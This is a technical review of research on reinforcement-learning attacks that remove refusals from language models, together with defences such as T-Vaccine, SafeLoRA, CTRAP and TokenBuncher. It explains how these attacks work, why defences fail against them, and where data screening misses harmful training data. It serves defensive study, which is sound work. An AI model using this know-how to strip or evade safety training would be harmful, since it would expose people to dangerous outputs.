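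The two costs can be separated. Let $p$ be the original distribution, $z$ the probability it gave to all rewarded replies together, and $p_+$ the original distribution restricted to those replies. For any new distribution $q$ that gives only rewarded replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{z}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+)$$

The first term measures the change in behaviour, which is 3.91 for both trainers. The second measures the change in wording, which is zero for RL and 5.30 for the supervised examples. In a long answer, the second term can become much larger than the first, because every token that the model would not have chosen adds to it.

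Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that $p_+$ is the closest distribution to the original among those that always earn a yes-or-no reward. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully successful policy the model can represent. Supervised training instead fits the model to its examples, however far that moves it from the original.

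### KL divergence after the two attacks

Liu and colleagues measured how far each attack moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the original model:

| KL divergence from the original model | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| After a supervised attack | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After an RL attack | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The supervised attack moved the model about six times as far as the RL attack did on both kinds of prompt. Divergence under the supervised attack rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, while under the RL attack it stayed low throughout.

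This is what the explanation predicts, but the runs differed in more than the source of the text. Liu and colleagues also attribute the gap to the supervised run's larger learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and to the clipping in RL. A test of the source alone would hold the learning rate and clipping constant.

The KL figures for ordinary prompts are more relevant, because there was no refusal to remove, so any change was a side effect. However, those prompts came from open-ended chat benchmarks, where the supervised attack barely lowered the model's utility score (from 7.48 to 7.44). The model got worse at classification and school mathematics, for which the paper gives no KL figures. The measurements therefore show that the supervised attack changed the model more, but they don't link that change to the abilities it lost.

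### How can a reversal register as 0.03?

A divergence of 0.03 nats would be far too small for a model that went from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing, if it were measured over complete answers. Grouping answers into refusals and compliant answers can't increase the measured divergence, so the divergence over complete answers must be at least as large as the divergence between the two groups' rates before and after the attack. Moving from 2% compliance to 98% requires a divergence of at least 3.74 nats, while 0.03 nats would allow a rise from 2% to only about 6%.

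The published figure is therefore almost certainly an average per token, although the paper does not say so. The divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. In a hypothetical 500-token answer, if the divergence is 3.74 nats at the first token, where the model commits to refusing or complying, and 0.0225 at each of the others, the average is 0.03. Even if the model had originally complied only once in 10,000 attempts, switching to near-certain compliance would add only about 9.2 nats to the total, or 0.018 per token.

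As with entropy, averaging KL over a long answer can hide a complete change of behaviour in its first few tokens. Liu and colleagues could settle whether the change is concentrated there by reporting KL at each position.

Over 500 tokens, an average of 0.18 nats per token adds up to 90 nats, and an average of 0.03 adds up to 15. The choice to comply accounts for perhaps 4 nats in either case, so nearly all of the difference between the attacks probably comes from the rest of the answer, including its wording, format and content.

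Neither figure is large by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models on GSM8K with settings from mild to aggressive, and most runs stayed at or below 0.3 per token.

A low average doesn't guarantee that abilities survive, either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much performance on an earlier task can fall:

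$$|\Delta\eta|\le B\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $\Delta\eta$ is the change in the expected score, $B$ the range of possible scores, $T$ the maximum length of an answer and $\bar{D}$ the average KL per token on the earlier task. With scores from 0 to 1, 500 tokens and an average KL of 0.02, the limit is 2.2, which is more than the model could lose. On the harmful prompts, an average of 0.03 accompanied an almost complete loss of refusals, which also shows that a small average KL doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

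### The objective or the source of the text?

Most research on forgetting attributes the smaller loss of abilities under RL to the source of the training text rather than to the RL objective. None of the studies below trained models to comply with harmful requests, so applying their results to attacks is an inference.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either RL or supervised training, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the Pareto frontiers. For the same improvement in the new skill, RL caused little loss elsewhere, while supervised training weakened the model's old abilities. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

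To find out which part of RL mattered, they compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

A method that amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as training proceeds, behaved like GRPO. Adding bad answers to off-policy training did not help.

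Shenfeld and colleagues used a smaller experiment to separate the effect of the training method from that of the distribution it trains towards. They trained a simple network to label handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could answer with any digit of the correct parity, so many different labellings were correct. They calculated the correct labelling closest to the network's existing outputs and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did under RL. This suggests that RL has no special ability to prevent forgetting, and that supervised training does as well or better when its examples require little unnecessary change.

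In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, it made little difference to remove the KL penalty from GRPO or to replace GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. This counts against the alternative explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025) that RL does less damage because of how it calculates advantages.

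One of their results complicates the simple story about someone else's wording:

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on MMLU | Average loss on other tasks | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers from a larger model | 28.9 points | 48.4 |
| Supervised, its own correct answers from before training | 34.6 points | 39.3 |
| RL | 0.3 points | 4.1 |

In the second row, the model was trained on text in its own style, yet it forgot more than it did when trained on text from another source. In theory, those answers should have been nearly ideal, because the original model's correct answers are a sample from $p_+$, the closest successful distribution. The model probably forgot more because the training set holds only a few answers to each question, so repeated training pulls it towards those particular sentences rather than the full range it would have written.

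Supervised training seems to avoid this forgetting when the model trains on text it has freshly written. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which trained models to reason more briefly without using rewards, found that freshly sampled answers preserved accuracy while a fixed set damaged it. *TMS* (2026) also reduced forgetting without rewards, by keeping the training text close to what the changing model would write.

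*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives RL's advantage from its objective, specifically the direction of the KL divergence that it minimises, but assumes a training target that explicitly retains the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues show in a simulation that the direction alone doesn't determine which method forgets less. RL forgot slightly more than supervised training when the starting distribution had one peak, and less when it had separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task. They argue that language models resemble the second case, but that RL forgets less there because the model trains on answers it samples itself.

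### Limits of the explanation

KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than the digit experiment suggests. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment, but 71% in the language models of Shenfeld and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their runs, or about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one data set and often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six runs.

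*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift in a small experiment. A supervised run and an on-policy run drifted almost equally, but the supervised run retained 83% of earlier performance and the on-policy run retained 95%. The source of the training text may therefore affect how much performance a model retains in ways that a single distance doesn't capture.

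RL can also cause substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent reasoning tasks in succession. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised training. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. These results fit the large losses that Microsoft's RL attack caused in a few models.

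*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that even entirely correct examples can disturb earlier learning, because training also fits their style. This is consistent with the suspicion that imitating Alpaca-7B's style caused much of the damage in Feng and colleagues' supervised attack.

### What changes inside the model?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL spares abilities because it changes fewer of the model's weights. They found that the updates only appeared sparse because a low-precision number format rounded very small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but the models performed identically. The size of the weight changes also predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

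Gemma3-12B-It's average harmfulness rating fell by two points after the attack in the rating test by Russinovich and colleagues. Each rating was an average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by their probabilities, so the test measures the change at a single token rather than averaging it over a long answer. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, a two-point fall implies a divergence of at least 0.10 nats at that token. The model and attack differ from those in the Llama 3 measurements, but an attack can change one judgement considerably while the average divergence over a long answer stays low.

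In a second test, Russinovich and colleagues examined the refusal subspace, a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They estimated it in Gemma2-9B-It before and after the single-prompt attack, then blocked each version while the model answered 42 harmful requests. Blocking the original subspace cut refusals from 100% to 28.6%, and blocking the attacked model's version cut them to 61.9%. The two subspaces overlapped only partly, which suggests that the attack altered the mechanism behind refusals rather than simply erasing it. The researchers did not test a randomly chosen subspace, so part of either drop could come from the disturbance that blocking any subspace would cause.

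Neither test included a supervised attack, so the tests offer some evidence about what RL changes but can't show that it changes less than supervised training does.

Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks by mapping how refusals respond to random changes in the weights. An aligned model usually sits in a "safety basin", meaning that it keeps refusing after small random changes, but its refusals drop sharply once the changes pass a certain size. The researchers moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights along random directions and repeated their search for refusal phrases at each point. The supervised attack shrank the basin, and the RL attack almost flattened it.

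The map is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because it measures refusals and not abilities. Measuring GSM8K accuracy under the same random changes would show whether the RL model's abilities are also more robust than the supervised model's. Even for refusals, the RL model's map was bound to be nearly flat, because the model already gave no recognisable refusals before any random change, and random changes would rarely restore them. The supervised model still refused some requests, so its map could show a basin. Comparing attacks with equal success rates would remove this difference. The crude phrase search is a bigger problem here too, because large random changes can reduce a model to gibberish.

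## Why do defences built against supervised attacks stop fewer RL attacks?

Most of these defences prepare a model to resist training on a fixed set of harmful answers, which a reinforcement-learning (RL) attack never uses. Published tests leave little doubt that the older defences fail under RL, but it is less certain that they fail by more than they do under supervised attacks. Only Liu and colleagues tested the same defences against both kinds of attack, and one of the two defences they tested worked about equally well against each.

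### How the defences work

A defence can act before the model's release, during a customer's training run, or after that run. Only defences that act before release can protect an open-weight model.

Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the network. During safety training, Vaccine looks for the small shift that would weaken refusals most, applies it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. T-Vaccine (Targeted Vaccine) does this only in the layers that matter most for safety.

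Booster simulates the attack itself. Let $h(\theta)$ be the supervised loss on a set of harmful answers, which is high when the model finds those answers improbable. Booster takes one imaginary training step that lowers this loss, then adds a penalty for how far it fell:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

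Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary safety-training loss, $\alpha$ is the size of the imaginary step and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.2, the difference in brackets is 0.8. Training then favours parameters from which the same step would lower the loss less, perhaps only to 3.9, so that a real attacker would make slower progress.

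RepNoise is designed to remove the information about harmful answers that an attack would recover, by adding noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. Two further terms in its loss suppress harmful responses and preserve harmless behaviour. If RepNoise removed all of this information, an attacker would have to teach the model the harmful answers from scratch.

CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make a model useless if an attacker overcomes its refusals. CTRAP adds a "collapse trap" to safety training. If later updates move the parameters in a harmful direction, the model should lose its basic command of language and, for example, repeat a meaningless token. The trap should stay inactive during harmless fine-tuning. SEAM reshapes the loss around the model's parameters so that the steps of harmful fine-tuning also damage the model's general abilities.

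SafeLoRA acts after training. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning made to one of the model's weight matrices, and $P\Delta W$ the part of that change that lies in a set of directions considered safe. One version of SafeLoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$ wherever the two are too dissimilar:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\,P\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|P\Delta W\|}<\tau$$

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two changes point the same way, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. Another version corrects a fixed number of matrices instead.

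| Defence | When it acts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, T-Vaccine | Before release | The attack disturbs embeddings much as the simulation did |
| Booster | Before release | The attack makes answers like the defender's examples more likely |
| RepNoise | Before release | The attack needs information that the defence has removed |
| CTRAP, SEAM | Before release | The attack's updates resemble the simulated ones closely enough to trigger the collapse |
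| SafeLoRA | After training | The defender still holds the weights |
| Data screening | Before training | The harm is visible in the customer's data |

### Why a simulated supervised attack is a poor guide to RL

Suppose the developer of the customer-service model wants to stop anyone from making it informal. The developer simulates supervised training on "Howdy, partner!" and adjusts the model until that training has little effect. Someone then trains the model with RL, rewarding any informal reply. The model almost never writes "Howdy, partner!", so RL mostly reinforces "Hi there!" and "Hey!", which the developer's simulated training never included.

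The same mismatch appears in the gradients. A supervised attack moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is a fixed set of harmful requests and answers. Leaving aside any KL penalty, an RL attack moves them in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

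where $A(x,y)$ is the advantage of the answer. A defender with a similar data set can estimate the first direction before releasing the model. The second depends on which answers the model writes at that moment and how the attacker scores them. A different scoring function would favour different answers and lead the model along another path. Feng and colleagues give this unpredictability as the main reason why defences that simulate supervised training don't carry over to RL.

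RL may also avoid a collapse trap. If an update starts to turn the model's answers into gibberish and the scoring function gives gibberish a low score, later updates push the model away from it. A supervised attack has no such correction, because its loss depends only on the supplied answers.

Simulating supervised attacks may still help defend a model against RL, because both kinds of attack have to turn refusal into compliance. A defence that prevented this change under any kind of pressure would work against both. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection carries over.

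### Four defences under RL

Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise and CTRAP to the three models from their attack comparison and attacked each with four RL algorithms. The latest version of their paper adds Booster and SEAM. Its text still gives average reductions in harmful score only for RepNoise (2.7 points) and CTRAP (10.1 points), and both averages are too high.

They are too high because they include harmful scores measured before any attack. RepNoise lowered those from an average of 13.0% to 4.3%, but this reflects better ordinary refusals, not resistance to retraining. The CTRAP average also predates a correction to the scores for Ministral-8B-Instruct. In an earlier version of the paper, all eight of CTRAP's post-attack harmful scores for that model were identical to those for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, almost certainly because of a copying error. The latest version replaces the Ministral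 scores but keeps the old averages in the text.

Counting only attacked models and using the corrected scores gives these reductions:

| Defence | Reduction stated in the text | Reduction on attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| CTRAP | 10.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Booster | None given | 10.1 points |
| SEAM | None given | 6.2 points |

(The two figures of 10.1 match by coincidence.) Without a defence, the average harmful score after RL was about 63%, so the score stayed above 50% even with Booster.

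RepNoise's average reduction of 1.2 points is hard to distinguish from no effect. In 10 of the 24 comparisons, the model with RepNoise ended up more harmful than the model without it. On the two Qwen models, the average harmful score was 1.5 points higher with RepNoise than with no defence, and the overall reduction comes entirely from Ministral.

The RepNoise results also suggest that the defence had removed little of the model's harmful capability. Before the attack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RepNoise still gave unsafe answers to 6% of HarmBench requests, so RL had some unsafe answers to reinforce. After the attacks, a judge rated the usefulness of its answers at an average of 8.9 out of 10, against 9.1 for the undefended model. On WMDP-evil, the test of expert harmful questions, it scored between 59% and 65%, against 63% to 65% without the defence. WMDP-evil is a harsh test of RepNoise,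 because the defence was trained on the more general requests in BeaverTails and there was no particular reason to expect it to remove specialist biology. The usefulness ratings are therefore stronger evidence against the defence than the WMDP-evil scores.

CTRAP's protection depended heavily on the RL algorithm. Averaged over the two Qwen models, CTRAP lowered the harmful score by 14.8 points under one algorithm and by only 1.3 under another. Since the attacker chooses the algorithm, the smaller figure is a better guide to how much protection a defender can expect.

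Feng and colleagues report that the protection from the older defences was "all gone" after at most 50 training steps, which take about 50 minutes of GPU time on the 7B model. They base this on the two Qwen models' training curves, which track the harmfulness of the rollouts instead of answers to the separate test requests. "All gone" fits RepNoise but is too strong for CTRAP, which still lowered the Qwen models' final harmful score by about 7 points on average.

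### Were the defences given a fair test?

Feng and colleagues gave the older defences the same harmful data set as their own defence, TokenBuncher, but ran them with default settings and did not retune them for RL. The results therefore show how the defences perform as published, and versions adapted to RL might do better.

The same paper shows that the default settings already cost the models a good deal of ability:

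| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any attack | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| RepNoise | 77.0% | 66.8% | 50.2% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 45.0% | 27.6% |

Few developers would release a model that had lost half its score on MMLU-Pro. If stronger settings reduced the score further, retuning CTRAP for RL would not make it practical. But losses this large could also mean that the default settings suit these models badly, in which case better settings might improve both ability and protection. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

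The losses also make CTRAP's apparent best result harder to interpret. After RL, the usefulness of the attacked 7B model's answers averaged 6.4 out of 10, against 9.1 without the defence, and its WMDP-evil scores were roughly 10 to 20 points lower. The collapse trap could have worked as intended, or the lower scores could come from damage CTRAP did before the attack. Measuring GSM8K and MMLU-Pro again after the attack would help distinguish the two, since a working trap should lower those scores further.

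A bigger gap in this experiment is that it includes no supervised attack on the models protected by the four older defences. A high harmful score after RL could equally mean that RL defeats a defence that otherwise works, or that the defence, with these settings and on these models, would not have stopped a supervised attack either. For SEAM, there is some evidence against the second explanation. When Feng and colleagues added part of SEAM's training to a model that already had TokenBuncher, even a little supervised harmful training substantially damaged the model's abilities, which is the effect SEAM was designed to have. That test used a modified version of SEAM alongside another defence, so it is weak evidence about SEAM alone.

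Researchers could test the ideas behind these defences, and not just their current versions, by adapting each one to simulate an RL attack. Booster, for example, could simulate an RL update in place of the supervised one. This would take a lot of compute, because at every simulated step the model would have to write several answers and a scoring function would have to rate them. The defender would also have to guess how an attacker would score answers, although a defence that worked against several scoring functions might work against others too.

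### The same defence against both attacks

Liu and colleagues provide the missing comparison for two other defences, T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA, on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested T-Vaccine with two training sets, their own set of 64 harmful prompts and the original T-Vaccine paper's mix of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples.

| Training set | Attack | Attack success without T-Vaccine | With T-Vaccine | Change in points |
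|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 harmful prompts | Supervised | 84.28% | 69.60% | −14.68 |
| 64 harmful prompts | RL | 96.86% | 90.16% | −6.70 |
| 1,000 mixed examples | Supervised | 72.34% | 66.36% | −5.98 |
| 1,000 mixed examples | RL | 97.67% | 98.47% | +0.80 |

In the first comparison, T-Vaccine lowered the supervised attack's success rate by more than twice as many percentage points as the RL attack's. The most important result for a defender is that the RL attack still succeeded on 90% of requests. But the difference in points is weak evidence that T-Vaccine works less well against RL, because the RL attack's success rate started so close to 100%.

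T-Vaccine did more against the RL attack, however, when measured by the relative change in failure rate or in the odds of success. With the 64 prompts, it raised the supervised attack's failure rate from 15.7% to 30.4%, slightly less than double, and the RL attack's from 3.1% to 9.8%, about triple. It divided the supervised attack's odds of success by 2.3 and the RL attack's by 3.4.

That reversal does not arise with the mixed data set, because RL success rose by 0.80 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mixture of harmful and harmless data helped the RL attack to generalise, but the rise needs no explanation, since chance would produce a change of about that size with 820 test requests. The test could hardly have detected a benefit either, because RL success would have fallen by only about 0.7 points if T-Vaccine had reduced the odds of success by the same factor for both attacks.

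The RL attack also trained for longer than the supervised attack. In the main comparison, which supplied the undefended results for the 64 prompts, it made four times as many passes over the data. Some of its success against the defence may come from this extra training. A cleaner experiment would first weaken the RL attack until both attacks succeeded equally often on the undefended model, and then add T-Vaccine.

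For SafeLoRA, the study reports the average harmfulness rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the defence, the ratings are again close to 5, but the stronger of its two settings lowers them substantially.

| Average harmfulness rating | No defence | SafeLoRA, fixed number of matrices | SafeLoRA, similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attack | 4.81 | 4.49 | 3.12 |
| RL attack | 4.96 | 4.68 | 3.33 |

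The threshold version of SafeLoRA lowered the rating by 1.69 for the supervised attack and 1.63 for the RL attack. The model's rating before any attack was 1.15, so this version undid about 46% of the supervised attack's effect and 43% of the RL attack's. The version with a fixed number of matrices lowered the rating by 0.32 for the supervised attack and 0.28 for the RL attack. These differences are too small to support Liu and colleagues' general conclusion that RL attacks are significantly more robust than supervised ones to existing defences.

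They also report that the RL model kept more of its utility after SafeLoRA. This holds for accuracy, which was 79.60% for RL and 72.47% for the supervised attack with the threshold version, but not for the utility score on open-ended answers, which was 7.40 for RL and 7.75 for the supervised attack.

SafeLoRA's even performance fits the explanation based on simulation. It corrects whatever change the training made to the weights, without predicting which answers the attacker will train on, so its effectiveness should depend less on the type of attack. T-Vaccine does simulate an attack, and it lost more in percentage points when the real attack used RL. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers one defence of each kind and one model, and because of the ceiling effect. SafeLoRA also cannot protect open-weight models, because an attacker who holds the weights can leave the correction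 out.

Feng et al. and Liu et al. both cite earlier work by Rosati et al. on harmful preference training and RL as evidence that existing defences often fail against RL. All three groups therefore agree that a developer should not rely on defences designed for supervised attacks. Researchers have still not measured well how much worse those defences do against RL.

### Screening the training data

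A hosted service can check a customer's data before training begins. With supervised data, a moderation model can read each request with its answer and reject the pair if the answer is harmful. Even in supervised attacks, this check can miss harmful data. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside otherwise harmless training examples, and moderation models that judged each example as a whole detected far fewer of them.

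An and colleagues therefore propose a defence that works during training and regulates what the model learns from each token instead of accepting or rejecting whole examples. The defence is a modified form of supervised fine-tuning, so it can't be applied directly to a run where the customer supplies no answers.

An RL data set may contain no answers to check, but the service can still screen the prompts. This would catch attacks that train on openly harmful requests, as most published RL attacks did. It would be less reliable against attacks like the one by Russinovich and colleagues, which needed only one relatively mild prompt.

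Blocking every harmful prompt would also block legitimate safety training, which needs such prompts to teach a model to refuse them. Feng and colleagues trained their defence on 10,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails, the same public data set that supplied the prompts for their attack. A customer who rewards refusals could therefore upload the same prompts as one who rewards compliance.

The service could also screen the answers the model writes during training. Early in an attack, most of these are refusals, so screening them finds little. Harmful answers that appear later don't prove an attack either, because safety training also produces some and gives them low scores. The prompts and answers look much the same in both cases but the scoring differs, so Huang and colleagues designed Bait to examine the reward function instead of the data.

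Services can also defend a model during training by mixing in safety examples, freezing the parameters most important for refusals, or limiting updates that would weaken refusals. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested any of these under RL. Freezing parameters and limiting updates do not depend on who wrote the training text, so they may carry over to RL better than defences that simulate a supervised attack.

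## Can a model be trained to resist RL attacks?

In published tests, specially trained models have withstood reinforcement-learning (RL) attacks that removed the refusals of ordinary models. But the developers of the defences ran those tests themselves, and the attacks were short. Two defences target RL directly. TokenBuncher, by Feng and colleagues, is meant to make a model's answers to harmful queries nearly uniform. Reward Neutralization, which Cao (2025) proposed in *Fight Fire with Fire*, trains a model to give refusals so short and similar that an attacker's scoring function scores them almost equally.

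### Lowering entropy directly

Feng and colleagues began with the simplest defence that the entropy bound suggests. In direct entropy minimisation, the developer has the model answer a set of harmful queries $D_{\text{aux}}$ and uses the average entropy per token, $\bar{H}$, as a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DEM}}(\theta)=\sum_{q\in D_{\text{aux}}}\bar{H}\big(p_\theta(y\mid q)\big)$$

This helped only partly. The defence lowered the 7B Qwen model's harmful score after an RL attack from 78.59% to 42.49% on StrongREJECT, but only from 45.00% to 40.50% on HarmBench. The 3B model's score fell from 75.52% to 49.52% on StrongREJECT and from 45.75% to 36.50% on HarmBench.

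Feng and colleagues blame poor generalisation, because the model's answers to some of the attacker's queries still varied.

Another possible weakness of the loss is that it treats all answers alike. If the model complies with a harmful query during defensive training, minimising entropy also makes the rest of that answer more predictable.

### Entropy as a reward

TokenBuncher uses RL for the defence as well. For each query, the model writes four answers, and GRPO reinforces those with the highest reward:

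$$R(q,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar{H}\big(p_\theta(y\mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is harmful}\\[4pt]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is ordinary}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the defensive training. Answers to harmful queries receive a higher reward when their entropy is lower, while the reward on ordinary queries is highest when the model behaves as it did before this training.

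Suppose the customer-service model writes three formal replies, each with an average entropy of 0.10, and one informal reply with 0.30. The rewards are −0.10 for each formal reply and −0.30 for the informal one. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73, which are the advantages from the earlier attack example with the signs reversed. This update makes the informal reply rarer, whereas minimising entropy directly would have made all four replies more predictable.

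However, the reward does not depend on whether a reply is a refusal. If the informal reply had been the more predictable one, the same update would have reinforced it. The method therefore relies on refusals being the model's most uniform answers to harmful queries. This seems to have been true of the three models Feng and colleagues defended, which all had harmful scores of 0% before any attack.

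RL also can't suppress an answer that never appears during training. The defensive training ran for 200 steps of 32 queries each, drawn from 10,000 harmful queries in BeaverTails and 800 ordinary ones. With four answers per query, the model produced at most 25,600 answers. A compliant answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts would probably appear fewer than three times, so some rare compliant answers could survive training and be found by an attacker.

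The results for the 7B model separate the contributions of TokenBuncher's parts. The last row adds the Token Noiser, a second kind of training.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after an RL attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.00% | 78.59% | 65.34% |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 40.50% | 42.49% | 56.44% |
| Entropy as a reward | 1.25% | 2.24% | 46.67% |
| Full TokenBuncher | 0.75% | 0.32% | 7.96% |

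Using entropy as a reward reduces the harmful score almost to zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the noiser adds little on either benchmark. But the model in the third row still scored 46.67% on WMDP-evil, the test of expert questions asked with a harmful purpose. If it knew the answers to between 50% and 73% of these questions, as the undefended 7B model did on the original versions, it must have answered roughly two thirds or more of them to reach that score, even though it refused nearly all the standard harmful requests. Low scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT are therefore not enough to show that a defence works.

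### The Token Noiser

The Token Noiser changes what happens when an attack does weaken a refusal. When a model is nearly certain of the next token in its refusal, the other tokens have very little probability but are still ranked. Once the attack lowers the refusal token's probability, the harmful continuations that ranked highest among the rest become the most likely.

Suppose the customer-service model opens with "Dear" 99% of the time, "Hi" 0.75% and "Hey" 0.25%. If an attack suppresses "Dear" and leaves the ratio of the other two alone, the model opens with "Hi" 75% of the time and "Hey" 25%. If the developer had first spread that remaining 1% evenly over a thousand tokens, including "Hi" and "Hey", the same attack would leave each of the two with a probability of 0.1%, and the model would open with some other random token 99.8% of the time.

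The noiser trains the model towards this kind of distribution on harmful queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}}(q,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-(1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y_t^{\star}\mid q,y_{<t})-\lambda\sum_{y\in V'}\tilde{z}_y\log p_\theta(y\mid q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t^{\star}$ is the dominant token of the safe answer at position $t$, and $V'$ contains every other token in the vocabulary. The weights $\tilde{z}_y$ are random numbers scaled to sum to 1. The experiments use $\lambda=0.1$, so the target gives 90% of the probability to the safe token and spreads the other 10% over the rest.

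Feng and colleagues draw new random weights at each step, so over many steps every unlikely token gets the same average weight. This makes the noiser similar to label smoothing, a common training technique that gives every wrong option a small, equal share of probability. The noiser probably works mainly by evening out the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

For the first 25 of the 200 steps, TokenBuncher uses only the entropy reward. After that, it alternates between the reward, which lowers entropy, and the noiser, which raises it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that matched the noiser's average target exactly would have an entropy of about 1.5 nats per token, which is high for a stock refusal. The finished model must be a compromise between the two objectives, so the entropy bound alone can't explain why it resists attack. Measuring its entropy on harmful queries would show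 which objective had more influence.

The noiser matters most against an attacker who knows about the defence. Feng and colleagues designed one attack to undo the entropy training. Without the noiser, the attack raised the 7B model's harmful score to 44.75% on HarmBench and 71.88% on StrongREJECT, about as high as with no defence. Adding the noiser kept both scores below 2%.

The attack also damages the defended model's general abilities, as intended. A standard RL attack on the 7B model with full TokenBuncher lowered its GSM8K score from 87.6% to 68.8% and its MMLU-Pro score from 56.1% to 45.1%. Without the noiser, the attacked model still scored 89.0% on GSM8K.

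This general damage is too small to explain the score of 7.96% on WMDP-evil, which is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must have given no usable answer to most of the questions. It may have refused or written gibberish, neither of which would help an attacker.

### Results on three models

Feng and colleagues attacked three defended models with four RL algorithms and measured each result on two sets of requests. The highest of the 24 harmful scores was 1.92%. Without a defence, the same attacks produced an average score of about 63%.

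The averages in the paper's text don't match its results. The text gives an average harmful score of 0.28%, but the 24 scores for attacked models average 0.60%, or 0.48% if the six scores of 0% from before any attack are included. The text also claims a reduction of 52.4%, which can be reproduced only in percentage points and only by including models that nobody had attacked. For attacked models alone, the reduction is 62.3 points. The first error overstates the defence's effect and the second understates it, but neither changes the conclusion.

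The attacked models' answers were also much less useful with TokenBuncher, averaging 0.94 on the judge's scale from 0 to 10, while most of the averages for undefended models were around 9. On WMDP-evil, the defended models scored between 3% and 11% after an attack, and the undefended ones between 41% and 65%.

The defence had little effect on ordinary tasks. Across GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, the three models' scores fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The largest drop was 2.6 points, for the 3B model on MATH, and some scores rose slightly. Scores on a set of creative-thinking tasks also barely changed. These tasks are a sensible check because a defence that lowered entropy everywhere would make a model's writing repetitive.

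None of these tests includes harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. A defence that trains a model to give one fixed answer to anything dangerous might easily make it give that answer to these questions too, and testing it on mathematics problems would not reveal this.

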